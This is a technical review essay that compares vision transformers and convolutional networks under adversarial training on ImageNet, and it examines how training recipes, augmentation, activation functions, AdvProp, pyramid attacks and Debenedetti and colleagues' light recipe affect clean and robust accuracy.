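DeiT-S also trained stably with the ResNet recipe, but its clean accuracy fell by 6.6 points to 59.9% and its robust accuracy against hundred-step PGD fell by 8.4 points to 31.9%. Bai and colleagues argue that the transformer overfits without heavy augmentation, and that SGD suits it poorly because its attention layers have very uneven gradients, which AdamW evens out by scaling the step for each parameter. They changed the optimizer and the augmentation together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Debenedetti and colleagues later reached 37.90% robust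 accuracy with DeiT-S and no heavy augmentation, which suggests that the missing augmentation was not the main problem.

### The gain came from the activation function

Bai and colleagues then tried to improve ResNet-50 by using parts of the transformer's training recipe. Adversarial training collapsed with AdamW, and it became very unstable and sometimes collapsed with RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix.

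Changing the activation function, the nonlinear function that a network applies between its layers, did help. ResNets use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and so has a kink at zero. Transformers use GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape. Earlier work had found that the kink weakens adversarial training, so Bai and colleagues replaced the ResNet's ReLU with GELU.

| Adversarially trained model | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
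|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU, ResNet recipe | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU, ResNet recipe | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S, transformer recipe with ramp | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |
| DeiT-S, ResNet recipe | 59.9% | 31.9% | not reported |

The new activation function added 9.1 points under AutoAttack and closed the gap to DeiT-S. The two results match to a hundredth of a point by luck, and Bai and colleagues don't report how much they varied between training runs. Still, a change unrelated to attention removed a gap of nine points.

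Bai and colleagues write in their abstract that convolutional networks can match transformers under attack "if they properly adopt Transformers' training recipes". For small perturbations, their experiments contradict this. The transformer's optimizer and augmentation made ResNet-50 worse or impossible to train, and the activation function is normally considered part of the architecture rather than the training recipe.

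The statement does hold for a different attack, which covers up to 10% of the image with textured patches. After standard training, ResNet-50 classified 19.7% of the attacked images correctly, and DeiT-S classified 47.7% correctly. Adding RandAugment and CutMix to ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy to 52.4%. CutMix alone gave most of the gain, presumably because it also pastes rectangles from other images into the training images.

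Later papers have repeated the account in Bai and colleagues' abstract. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that convolutional networks become as robust as transformers against PGD and AutoAttack once they adopt heavy augmentation and AdamW, although ResNet-50 failed under those changes in Bai and colleagues' experiments. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites the comparison as made "under unified training settings". *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review, describes vision transformers as more fragile in adversarial training and needing careful warm-up. Bai and colleagues' results do not really support that contrast, because ResNet-50 was also unstable when they trained it with the transformer's augmentation.

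### What a shared recipe can prove

In Bai and colleagues' results, how DeiT-S compares with ResNet-50 depends on the training recipes and the version of ResNet-50. If each model keeps its own recipe, DeiT-S leads the original ResNet-50 by 8.1 points against 100-step PGD and ties with the GELU version. If both use the ResNet recipe, DeiT-S ties with the original and trails the GELU version by 8.4 points. If both use the transformer recipe, there is no usable result for ResNet-50.

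Training both models with the same recipe removes one difference between them, but the recipe can still favor one model. Someone who had tried only the ResNet recipe might have concluded that transformers are less robust, while someone who had tried only the transformer recipe might have concluded that adversarial training does not work on ResNets. A collapsed run shows that a particular recipe does not work with a particular architecture, but it is very little evidence of how robust that architecture could become with a different recipe.

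In a later version of their paper, Shao and colleagues defend their choice of public models on similar grounds. They argue that a common setting may be suboptimal or biased towards some of the models, so they preferred models that their designers had tuned individually. The collapses support their point about common settings. But designers of public models generally tune for clean accuracy, so there is no reason to think that each architecture was at its most robust.

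Bai and colleagues' tests of out-of-distribution accuracy are better controlled, because ResNet-50 does train under the transformer recipe when there are no adversarial examples. With the same optimizer, schedule and augmentation, DeiT-S reached 12.2% on ImageNet-A and ResNet-50 reached 4.5%. They then tuned the recipe for ResNet-50, choosing SGD, a cosine schedule, RandAugment and MixUp, which raised its ImageNet-A accuracy to 6.3%. DeiT-S also stayed ahead on ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet. Because the gap remained under both the shared recipe and the tuned one, they attributed it to the self-attention architecture.

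The training recipe probably did not cause the transformer's advantage out of distribution, but the evidence that self-attention caused it is weaker. ResNet-50 and DeiT-S also differ in how they divide up the image, in their normalization layers and in their activation function. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) reports that convolutional networks can outperform transformers out of distribution once they adopt some of these design elements. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, compared transformers with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network modeled on them, and found no clear winner.

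### Later comparisons under adversarial training

According to *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022), some studies held that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks, while others held that they were equally vulnerable. Benchmarks covering many architectures seemed like a way to resolve the disagreement. *RobustART* (2021) aimed to compare 49 architectures fairly. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) criticized RobustART for aligning the training settings, which in their view left its models well short of the state of the art.

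The benchmark by Liu and colleagues only partly aligns training settings across architectures. They adversarially trained ConvNeXt and two kinds of transformer, ViT and Swin, for 300 epochs with AdamW, RandAugment, MixUp and Random Erasing. They trained ResNets with SGD for only 95 epochs, because some of the training strategies did not suit ResNets. They report using the same augmentation for the ResNets, which evidently trained successfully. In contrast, the combination of RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix had destabilized Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50.

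| Model | Parameters | Recipe | AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 84 million | AdamW, 300 epochs | 57.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84 million | AdamW, 300 epochs | 56.8% |
| ViT-B | 83 million | AdamW, 300 epochs | 49.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 42 million | SGD, 95 epochs | 42.2% |

Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B are half a point apart. This is a tie, because Liu and colleagues tested on 1,000 images, which gives each figure a sampling error of about 1.6 points. The two transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B, are 7.6 points apart, so the label "transformer" is a poor predictor of robustness. Even that difference may partly reflect the recipe, because Liu and colleagues started from Swin's settings, tested most of their changes on Swin-S, and then used the resulting recipe for ViT-B.

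In their introduction, Liu and colleagues write that adversarial training works much better on transformers than on convolutional networks. This is true only of the ResNets, which were trained for less than a third as many epochs and, in the table above, had half as many parameters. Later in the paper they conclude that convolutional networks are competitive, and credit modern design choices such as larger kernels and fewer normalization layers. The comparison with ConvNeXt supports that conclusion much better than the one with ResNets.

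The gap between a small transformer and ResNet-50 under AutoAttack at 4/255 varies a lot between studies. Bai and colleagues found a gap of 9.1 points with ReLU and none with GELU. In *EasyRobust* (2025), a software toolkit with its own trained models, ViT-S is 4.3 points ahead. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, the lead is 9.6 points over their own ResNet-50 and 6.8 over a ResNet-50 from RobustBench that another group trained.

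Changing only the attention layers is a cleaner way to isolate their effect. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) includes Isotropic ConvNeXt, an intermediate design between ViT and ConvNeXt that replaces a ViT's self-attention layers with convolutions. The study also tests convolutional stems, which replace the step that cuts the image into patches with a few convolutional layers.

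Many researchers still compare robust models trained with unequal recipes, often because they are studying a different question. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies whether adversarial examples made on robust models transfer better to other models. Its convolutional networks were trained without extra augmentation and stopped early based on their loss on clean validation images, while its vision transformers were trained for a fixed 300 epochs. The stated reason for the difference is that SGD does not suit transformers. This is a sensible way to get working models, but the stopping rule could explain any difference between the two groups.

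In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared four of Liu and colleagues' robust models (ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L). They generated images on which pairs of models disagreed and asked 60 people to classify them. They acknowledge that the models' training recipes "were not identical". According to them, ResNet-101 was trained with SGD on a shorter schedule, and the other three with AdamW and stronger augmentation. However, Liu and colleagues' description of their recipes shows no such difference in augmentation.

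Each of the four models predicted people's choices about as well as a coin flip (48.6% to 51.3%) on images where it disagreed with another model. All four share this failure, so unequal recipes cannot explain it. But when Reznik and colleagues took confidence into account, they found a weak positive match with people for the two convolutional networks. This match is harder to interpret because, although ConvNeXt-L shares its recipe with the two transformers, ResNet-101 differs from them in optimizer, schedule and size as well as in architecture.

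## The case for adding adversarial training to the standard recipe

A method that adds to a recipe is easier to test fairly than one that replaces it. Researchers can train one model with the standard recipe and another with adversarial examples added, then report the difference. Those who use adversarial examples to improve clean and out-of-distribution accuracy mostly work this way. They treat adversarial perturbation as one more augmentation, so their baseline should be standard training with the usual augmentation. Anyone who wants an accurate model would use that augmentation anyway, so a gain that disappears with RandAugment wouldn't help them.

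### AdvProp as the precedent

Xie and colleagues built AdvProp in this way for convolutional networks. Their EfficientNets already used AutoAugment, and they added the adversarial loss on top. AdvProp uses separate batch normalization layers for clean and adversarial images. These layers rescale the network's internal features by their mean and variance over the current batch. Both kinds of image share all the other weights, and AdvProp drops the adversarial normalization layers after training.

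The separate layers mattered most for small networks. With shared layers, EfficientNet-B0 was 0.9 points less accurate than with AdvProp, while the large B7 was only 0.1 points less accurate. B7's 85.1% accuracy with shared layers was still 0.6 points higher than with standard training. On ResNets, adversarial examples with shared layers lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points, whereas AdvProp raised it by 0.4 to 0.8.

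Xie and colleagues also trained each network with AutoAugment alone, AdvProp alone and both together. The last column below shows the gain from adding AdvProp to AutoAugment, which is the relevant comparison for this view.

| Network | Basic augmentation | AutoAugment | AdvProp | Both | AdvProp on top of AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.8% | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
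| EfficientNet-B3 | 81.0% | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.2% | +0.5 | +0.8 | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.0% | +0.5 | +0.9 | +1.2 | +0.7 |

These runs all used a budget of 4/255, which is too strong for B0. At 1/255, B0 reached 77.6%, 0.3 points above AutoAugment alone. In their main results, Xie and colleagues report the best of four attack strengths for each network. They compared the strengths on the same validation images used for the final score, so the smaller gains are probably slightly overstated.

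AdvProp's gain on B7 also depends on which ordinary augmentation it is compared with. Cubuk and colleagues reached 85.0% on B7 with RandAugment and no adversarial examples, 0.2 points below AdvProp with AutoAugment. Both groups report 84.0% with basic augmentation, so the figures should be roughly comparable. Xie and colleagues did not test AdvProp with RandAugment.

*Fast AdvProp* (Mei, Han and colleagues, 2022) combined a cheaper version of AdvProp with MixUp and with CutMix, on ResNets. Clean accuracy stayed about the same as with MixUp or CutMix alone. The mean corruption error on ImageNet-C (lower is better) fell from 58.9 to 55.0 with CutMix and from 53.4 to 52.2 with MixUp.

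### The loss and the attack in Pyramid Adversarial Training

Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2021), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, brought the idea to vision transformers. These have no batch normalization, so AdvProp's separate layers do not carry over. The loss has the same two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[L(\theta,\tilde{x},y) + \lambda \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{P}} L(\theta,\tilde{x}+\delta,y) + f(\theta)\right]$$

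Here $\tilde{x}$ is the training image after RandAugment, $\lambda$ weights the adversarial part, $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $f$ is the weight regularization. The attack starts from an image that RandAugment has already distorted, so the adversarial example is an augmentation on top of the others.

Herrmann and colleagues modify the maximum in the formula by drawing a random label and using PGD to move the image towards it. They do this to reduce label leaking. An ordinary attack pushes an image away from its true class, so the pattern of the perturbation depends on that class, and a network can learn to recognize the pattern instead of the object. When Herrmann and colleagues attacked the true label, their transformers did better on the perturbed images. With a random label, thePGD perturbation depends on an arbitrary class and reveals much less about the true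 one.

Mei and colleagues report a severe case of leaking. In one version of their method, training accuracy was 88.0% on adversarial images and 73.3% on clean ones, although the adversarial images should have been harder. The leak came through the batch statistics, and they stopped it by shuffling images between processors.

The "pyramid" is the shape of the perturbation. A pixel attack with a large budget can destroy the object in the image, after which the label is simply wrong. A change in brightness can be much larger in total and leave the object easy to recognize. Herrmann and colleagues wanted an attack that could make large changes of the second kind and small changes of the first, so they add up perturbations at several scales:

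$$x_a = C_{B_1}\left(\tilde{x} + \sum_{s\in S} m_s \cdot C_{B_{\varepsilon_s}}(\delta_s)\right), \qquad S = \{32, 16, 1\}, \quad m = \{20, 10, 1\}$$

At scale $s$, all pixels in a square of $s \times s$ share one value of $\delta_s$ per color channel. The inner clipping function $C_{B_{\varepsilon_s}}$ keeps that value within 6/255, the multiplier $m_s$ then enlarges it, and the outer function keeps the finished image within the normal range of pixel values. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, this gives:

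- 49 blocks of 32 × 32 pixels, each of which can shift by up to 120/255
- 196 blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, the size of the transformer's own patches, which can shift by up to 60/255
- 50,176 single pixels, which can shift by up to 6/255.

The coarsest level can change a block's color by almost half the full range, 30 times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255.

Most of the clean gain comes from the coarse changes. Clean accuracy was 80.42% with pixel attacks only, 81.20% with 16 × 16 blocks only, and 81.65% with both. Adding the 32 × 32 level raised it by only 0.06 points more. On ImageNet-C, however, blocks alone had a higher error than pixels alone (50.30 against 47.68). A stronger pixel attack could not replace the pyramid, because accuracy fell once the pixel perturbations exceeded a certain size.

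The last component is dropout and stochastic depth, which switch off random parts of the network during training. Researchers usually disable both for the adversarial images. With a two-part loss, the clean images then update a random part of the network while the adversarial images update all of it. Since the whole network is active at test time, this favors the adversarial images. Herrmann and colleagues instead use "matched" dropout and stochastic depth, which switch off the same parts for the clean image, for its adversarial copy and while PGD computes the perturbation.

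### How much came from the recipe and how much from the attack

The recipe follows the AugReg study by Steiner and colleagues. It uses RandAugment (2, 15), dropout of 0.1 and stochastic depth of 0.1. The optimizer is AdamW, with a batch size of 4096 and a peak learning rate of 0.001. The table gives results for ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet at 224 × 224. ImageNet-R is a test set of drawings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

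| Training | Clean | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ViT | 72.82% | 8.03% | 74.08 | 27.07% |
| Plain ViT + CutMix | 75.49% | 14.75% | 64.07 | 28.47% |
| Plain ViT + MixUp | 77.75% | 12.15% | 61.76 | 34.90% |
| RandAugment recipe | 79.92% | 17.48% | 52.46 | 38.24% |
| Recipe + random pixel noise | 79.72% | 17.81% | 52.83 | 39.01% |
| Recipe + random pyramid noise | 80.06% | 19.15% | 52.49 | 39.78% |
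| Recipe + pixel attacks | 80.42% | 19.15% | 47.68 | 45.39% |
| Recipe + pyramid attacks | 81.71% | 22.99% | 44.99 | 47.66% |

The recipe raised clean accuracy by 7.10 points, and the pyramid attacks added another 1.79. Comparing the finished model with the plain ViT would have shown a gain of 8.89 points, four fifths of it from the recipe. Herrmann and colleagues compare with the stronger baseline, as this view requires. Their abstract gives the gain as 1.82 points, which matches their result after fine-tuning at 384 × 384, where accuracy rose from 81.44% to 83.26%. On ImageNet-R the split is much more even, with 11.17 points from the recipe and 9.42 from the attacks.

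The two rows with random noise are a very good control, because the adversarial runs see extra, perturbed copies of the images and any perturbation of that shape might have helped. Random pyramid noise added only 0.14 points of clean accuracy and 1.54 points on ImageNet-R, so nearly all of the benefit depends on choosing the perturbation adversarially. The noise runs do not control for the attack's extra computation, but Herrmann and colleagues report that longer standard training did not improve the baseline.

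The method also raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.70% to 77.48% and that of MLP-Mixer, an architecture without attention or large convolutions, from 78.27% to 79.29%. Pixel attacks had lowered MLP-Mixer's accuracy by 1.1 points, so whether adversarial training helped or hurt this model depended on the choice of perturbation.

### How dropout can produce a trade-off

Many researchers have reported that adversarial training improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy. Herrmann and colleagues could produce or remove such a trade-off by changing only the regularization on the adversarial images.

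| ViT-B/16 | Clean | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment recipe | 79.92% | 17.48% | 52.46 | 38.24% | 29.08% |
| Pyramid, no dropout on adversarial images | 79.43% | 14.13% | 54.70 | 52.34% | 40.25% |
| Pyramid, matched dropout | 81.71% | 22.99% | 44.99 | 47.66% | 36.77% |

With matched dropout, the pyramid-trained model beats the baseline in every column. Without it, as the first two rows show, pyramid training improves accuracy on drawings and sketches by 11 to 14 points but lowers clean accuracy by half a point. That loss came from the mismatch in the training recipe, and a group that followed the usual practice of attacking without dropout would have blamed it on the adversarial examples.

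Matching raised clean accuracy but lowered accuracy by 4.68 points on ImageNet-R and 3.48 on ImageNet-Sketch. Removing dropout from the adversarial images also both makes the two halves unequal and reduces the total amount of regularization, so the experiment can't separate these effects. I suspect that the amount of regularization matters more. Using dropout on both halves but with different random masks would show whether the match itself matters.

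### Settings chosen for each test set

Herrmann and colleagues keep the recipe fixed in their main table, but not in the tables where they claim the best published results. For those, they chose the preprocessing, fine-tuning and dropout that worked best on each test set, so the result on each test set may well come from a different model. These choices lowered the ImageNet-C error from 44.99 to 41.42 and raised accuracy from 47.66% to 53.92% on ImageNet-R and from 36.77% to 41.04% on ImageNet-Sketch.

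This selection also seems to have affected the abstract, which reports a largest gain of 15.68 points on a robustness test set. That is exactly the difference between the tuned 53.92% on ImageNet-R and the untuned baseline's 38.24%. The matched comparison gives a gain of 9.42 points. The other 6.26 points come from settings chosen for the test set, some of which might have helped the baseline too. Removing dropout from the adversarial images accounts for most of those 6.26 points, raising accuracy to 52.34%, so the record on ImageNet-R probably comes with lower clean accuracy than the 81.71% in the main table.

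### The same idea over stronger baselines

The RandAugment recipe was not the strongest available baseline, as it omits MixUp and CutMix. Herrmann and colleagues found that CutMix did not help once they used RandAugment, but DeiT-B had already reached 81.8% at the same resolution by combining all three with other changes. That is slightly higher than the pyramid model's 81.71%, and DeiT-B used no adversarial examples. This is consistent with the measured gain of 1.79 points, but it is unclear how much of that gain a better recipe alone would have produced.

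*Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* contains the most direct test. Besides its own method, it re-tests the original pyramid attack on the smaller ViT-S/16, training for 300 epochs at each of two augmentation levels. The five-step attack added 1.28 points of accuracy over basic augmentation and 0.26 over RandAugment and MixUp. With the stronger augmentation, a three-step attack gave the largest gain, 0.35 points, and a one-step attack lowered accuracy by 0.38.

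The smaller model may explain part of the difference from the original 1.79 points, since small networks also gained less from AdvProp. It cannot explain the fall from 1.28 to 0.26, because only the augmentation changed. The re-test was not entirely fair, because the researchers kept the pyramid attack at its original 6/255 but tried six radii for their own method. The out-of-distribution gains held up much better. Over the stronger baseline, the five-step attack still added 4.98 points on ImageNet-R and 4.15 on Stylized-ImageNet.

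*Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2022, a different group from the one that compared DeiT-S with ResNet-50) reports a more favorable result. Its baseline ViT-B, trained with RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix, reached 82.0%, already above the pyramid model. The paper's method, HAT, raised that to 83.2%. HAT uses plain pixel attacks of up to 2/255 for the first 200 of 300 epochs and finishes with standard training.

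HAT's results also complicate the explanation for why pyramids work. HAT did not improve accuracy when its perturbation was restricted to low frequencies, meaning smooth, coarse changes (81.9%), but it kept most of its gain when the perturbation was restricted to high frequencies (83.0%). Herrmann and colleagues, by contrast, found coarse changes more useful than fine ones. A likely reason for the difference is perturbation size, since HAT's coarse changes had to stay within 2/255, while the pyramid's could reach 120/255.

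Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, perturb images using an image generator that encodes each picture as a grid of entries from a fixed codebook. A step along the gradient changes some of the entries, and the classifier trains on the picture the generator rebuilds from them. Their method (DAT) gained 1.55 points on ViT-B with the AugReg recipe. They also used it to fine-tune a much larger model, ViT-Huge, pretrained to fill in missing parts of images.

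| Method and model | Baseline | With adversarial examples | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid, ViT-B | 79.92% | 81.71% | 1.79 | 8.9% |
| Pyramid, ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 84.42% | 85.35% | 0.93 | 6.0% |
| Pyramid re-test, ViT-S, basic augmentation | 72.90% | 74.18% | 1.28 | 4.7% |
| Pyramid re-test, ViT-S, heavy augmentation | 79.84% | 80.10% | 0.26 | 1.3% |
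| DAT, ViT-B | 79.91% | 81.46% | 1.55 | 7.7% |
| DAT, ViT-Huge | 86.90% | 87.02% | 0.12 | 0.9% |
| HAT, ViT-B | 82.0% | 83.2% | 1.2 | 6.7% |
| HAT, Swin-B | 83.5% | 84.0% | 0.5 | 3.0% |
| HAT, VOLO-D5 | 86.1% | 86.3% | 0.2 | 1.4% |

Within each method, the gain in clean accuracy shrinks as the model or its training improves, except in the re-test with basic augmentation, which is the weaker of two baselines. Part of this is unavoidable because a more accurate model has fewer errors left to correct, but the share of errors removed also falls. Most of these rows differ in architecture, size or data as well as in baseline accuracy, so only the two ViT-S rows isolate the effect of augmentation.

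The gains from adversarial training persist better on out-of-distribution images than on the ordinary test set. On ViT-Huge, DAT added almost nothing to clean accuracy but raised accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet from 26.36% to 32.77%. Pyramid training added 6.67 points on ImageNet-A after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, compared with 5.51 using ImageNet alone. Researchers who care about unusual images therefore have a stronger reason to add adversarial examples to the standard recipe than those who care only about the ordinary test set.

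Even HAT's baseline is no longer the strongest for ViT-B. DeiT III reached 83.8% at the same resolution without adversarial examples, 0.6 points above HAT, but it trained for 800 epochs and HAT for only 300. Adversarial examples might improve DeiT III by a point or not at all, and the HAT experiments don't show which.

### Why these results do not settle the recipe for defenses

Herrmann and colleagues state that adversarial robustness is not their concern, and their main comparisons don't report robust accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack. Mao and colleagues attacked their models with FGSM, and DAT raised ViT-B's accuracy under this attack from 44.32% to 51.82%. FGSM takes a single step, so this is weak evidence about worst-case robustness.

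Pyramid training is also much weaker than a defense would need. It shows the model an unattacked copy of every image, and its attack targets a random class instead of maximizing the loss. PGD-based adversarial training applies both the augmentation and the strongest perturbation the attack can find to every training image. RandAugment (2, 15) might therefore be fine for pyramid training but too strong for PGD-based training. Even with pyramid training, a test on the tiny ViT-Ti/16 led Herrmann and colleagues to suggest tuning augmentation specifically for adversarial training.

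## The case for removing heavy augmentation

Debenedetti and colleagues argue that heavy augmentation should be removed because combining it with adversarial perturbations is too much for a vision transformer. Their light recipe keeps only basic augmentation: random cropping, horizontal flipping and color jitter. It also raises the weight decay from 0.05 to 0.5 and increases the perturbation budget gradually at the start of training.

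The case for removing heavy augmentation began with a mismatch between results from standard and adversarial training. After standard training, XCiT-S12, a transformer with 26 million parameters, beats a ResNet-50 by six points of clean accuracy. But after adversarial training with the standard recipe, it was almost seven points less robust than a ResNet-50 with GELU. That ResNet was trained without heavy augmentation, so the recipe could explain the gap just as well as the architecture.

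### Sixteen combinations on a small subset

Debenedetti and colleagues ran their search on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes because the full dataset would have taken too much compute. They mostly trained XCiT-N12, which has only 3 million parameters, using a single FGSM step from a random starting point with a budget of 4/255. They measured robust accuracy with APGD-CE, the first of the four attacks in AutoAttack, so the figures from the search are not comparable with AutoAttack results.

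XCiT uses convolutions, which give it some of the inductive bias that a plain vision transformer lacks. A convolutional stem replaces the usual patch embedding. In every layer, attention operates across feature channels instead of patches, and small convolutions exchange information between neighboring patches. If heavy augmentation mainly makes up for missing inductive bias, XCiT should need less of it than DeiT does.

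The first change tested was ε warm-up, which raises the perturbation budget linearly from zero over the early epochs. With the full budget from the first epoch, XCiT-N12 trained poorly at first and finished at 48.46% clean and 30.48% robust accuracy. With a 20-epoch warm-up, it reached 56.10% and 34.88%. A 30-epoch warm-up did no better.

They then trained XCiT-N12 with all sixteen combinations of MixUp, CutMix, RandAugment and Random Erasing, always on top of basic augmentation. Each cell below gives robust accuracy, with clean accuracy in parentheses.

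| | Neither | Random Erasing | RandAugment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mixing** | 39.22% (66.78%) | 39.22% (67.28%) | 37.64% (65.34%) | 37.62% (64.76%) |
| **MixUp** | 38.56% (61.04%) | 38.26% (60.46%) | 36.74% (57.16%) | 35.70% (55.64%) |
| **CutMix** | 36.30% (61.62%) | 35.74% (61.70%) | 32.92% (56.64%) | 32.40% (55.64%) |
| **MixUp and CutMix** | 38.18% (62.04%) | 37.20% (59.80%) | 36.06% (57.60%) | 35.38% (55.96%) |

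Basic augmentation alone gave 66.78% clean and 39.22% robust accuracy, while all four heavy augmentations together gave 56.64% and 35.38%. (The paper's appendix, which the table follows, gives 55.96% for that clean accuracy.) Removing the heavy augmentations raised robust accuracy by 3.84 points and clean accuracy by about ten. Only the run with Random Erasing alone did as well, and the paper left that augmentation out to keep the recipe simple.

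In the full grid, eight pairs of runs differ only in whether they use RandAugment, and it lowered robust accuracy in all eight, by 1.6 to 3.4 points. CutMix also lowered it in every pair, by as much as 5.2 points. MixUp lowered robust accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points without CutMix but raised it by 1.5 to 3.1 points with CutMix. This is probably because the paper's code builds on timm, which by default applies only one of the two to each batch, so turning on MixUp halves the use of CutMix. The least robust model was thus the one trained with three of the four augmentations, all but MixUp.

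These were apparently single runs, tested on 5,000 images, so each figure has a sampling error of about 0.7 points. The ranking of the best few combinations is therefore unreliable, but an effect with the same sign in eight pairs is unlikely to be due to chance.

Without heavy augmentation, a weight decay of 0.5 worked best of the seven values tested, giving 68.78% clean and 42.02% robust accuracy. The other six gave robust accuracies between 38.66% and 40.88%. The 0.5 setting is ten times DeiT's value but closer to the 0.3 that Dosovitskiy and colleagues used for standard training.

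### From 28.70% to 41.78% on the full dataset

Debenedetti and colleagues next trained XCiT-S12 on all 1,000 classes for 110 epochs and made the three changes one after another. They shortened the ε warm-up to ten epochs because each epoch now contained about ten times as many images.

| XCiT-S12 | Clean | AutoAttack at 4/255 | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 71.68% | 28.70% | |
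| + ε warm-up over 10 epochs | 71.98% | 29.36% | +0.66 |
| + basic augmentation only | 71.70% | 38.78% | +9.42 |
| + weight decay of 0.5 | 72.34% | 41.78% | +3.00 |

Removing the heavy augmentation accounted for nearly three quarters of the 13.08-point gain in robust accuracy. Clean accuracy ended slightly higher than it began. The model's robust accuracy was also 3.64 points higher than that of the leading ImageNet model on RobustBench at the time, a Wide-ResNet with 2.6 times as many parameters. Larger models trained with the light recipe were even more robust, with XCiT-M12 reaching 45.24% robust accuracy and XCiT-L12 reaching 47.60% with a two-step training attack.

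The three other architectures tested with the recipe include PoolFormer-M12, which has the layout of a transformer but averages neighboring patches instead of computing attention, and ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network.

| Model | Standard recipe: clean / AutoAttack | Light recipe: clean / AutoAttack | Gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 71.68% / 28.70% | 72.34% / 41.78% | 13.08 |
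| DeiT-S | 66.30% / 32.70% | 66.80% / 37.90% | 5.20 |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 65.88% / 34.08% | 66.16% / 34.72% | 0.64 |
| ConvNeXt-T | collapsed | 71.64% / 44.44% | |

ConvNeXt-T collapsed with heavy augmentation, with or without ε warm-up, but with the light recipe it was the most robust of the four architectures. In standard training, all four had higher clean accuracy with heavy augmentation, so the advantage of light augmentation is specific to adversarial training.

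The light recipe also improved robustness when models were trained and attacked with an $\ell_2$ budget, which limits the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. It raised XCiT-S12's robust accuracy from 29.38% to 39.94%, while clean accuracy fell by half a point. Robust accuracy rose by 5.1 points for DeiT-S and 3.9 for PoolFormer-M12, and ConvNeXt-T again trained successfully only with the light recipe.

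They also adversarially trained XCiT-S12 on ImageNet at 8/255 with each recipe, then fine-tuned both versions on four smaller datasets. The standard recipe failed at this larger budget until they added ε warm-up. The light-recipe version had higher clean accuracy on all four datasets and was more robust on each, by between 1.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 5.5 on Oxford Flowers.

The case for removing heavy augmentation is strong by the standards of the field. Removing it makes training simpler and barely lowers clean accuracy, and it improved every architecture that Debenedetti and colleagues tried. They conclude that researchers should stop reusing standard training recipes for adversarial training without examining them first.

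### Too much regularization, or too weak an attack

The first of their two explanations is that adversarial training is itself a strong regularizer. The perturbations already make the images hard to fit, so adding heavy augmentation uses up network capacity and improves generalization little. Bai and colleagues had explained the collapse of their DeiT-S in much the same way.

This explanation does not fit easily with the last step of the light recipe. If adversarial training regularizes enough by itself, it is unclear why ten times the weight decay should help. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the extra weight decay helps because the augmentation is gone, which implies that the model still needed some regularization from another source. The explanation might work better if it considered the kind of regularization, since weight decay constrains the network without making any image harder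 to recognize.

The second explanation concerns the training attack. If one step falls well short of the worst perturbation, the model trains on weak adversarial examples and then faces much stronger ones in the test. To measure the shortfall, they define the *attack effectiveness* of a $k$-step attack as

$$d_k = \frac{L(\theta, x+\delta_k, y) - L(\theta, x+\delta_{200}, y)}{L(\theta, x+\delta_{200}, y)},$$

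where $\delta_k$ is the perturbation that PGD finds in $k$ steps and $\delta_{200}$ the one it finds in 200. If one step raises the loss to 1.5 and 200 steps raise it to 2.0, then $d_1 = -0.25$, meaning that the one-step attack falls a quarter short. A value near zero means that the cheap attack is almost as damaging as the expensive one.

The 200-step attack is used to estimate the true maximum loss. To check that it was strong enough, PGD was run with up to 500 steps on sample images. The loss leveled off after about 100 steps, and twenty runs from different random starting points ended at very similar losses.

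They then measured $d_k$ on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images at intervals during training, for attacks of 1, 2, 5 and 10 steps. One-step attacks came closer to the 200-step loss on XCiT-S12 trained with the light recipe than on the GELU ResNet-50, and they were also highly effective on ConvNeXt-T. One-step attacks were very ineffective on XCiT-S12 trained with the standard recipe plus ε warm-up, even compared with the ResNet. Both XCiT runs used the same architecture, so the recipe must have changed how easily a short attack finds a damaging perturbation.

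The model that one-step attacks damaged most effectively also had the higher clean accuracy and by far the higher robust accuracy. Bad training can make a model easy to attack, but it does not explain the high attack effectiveness here.

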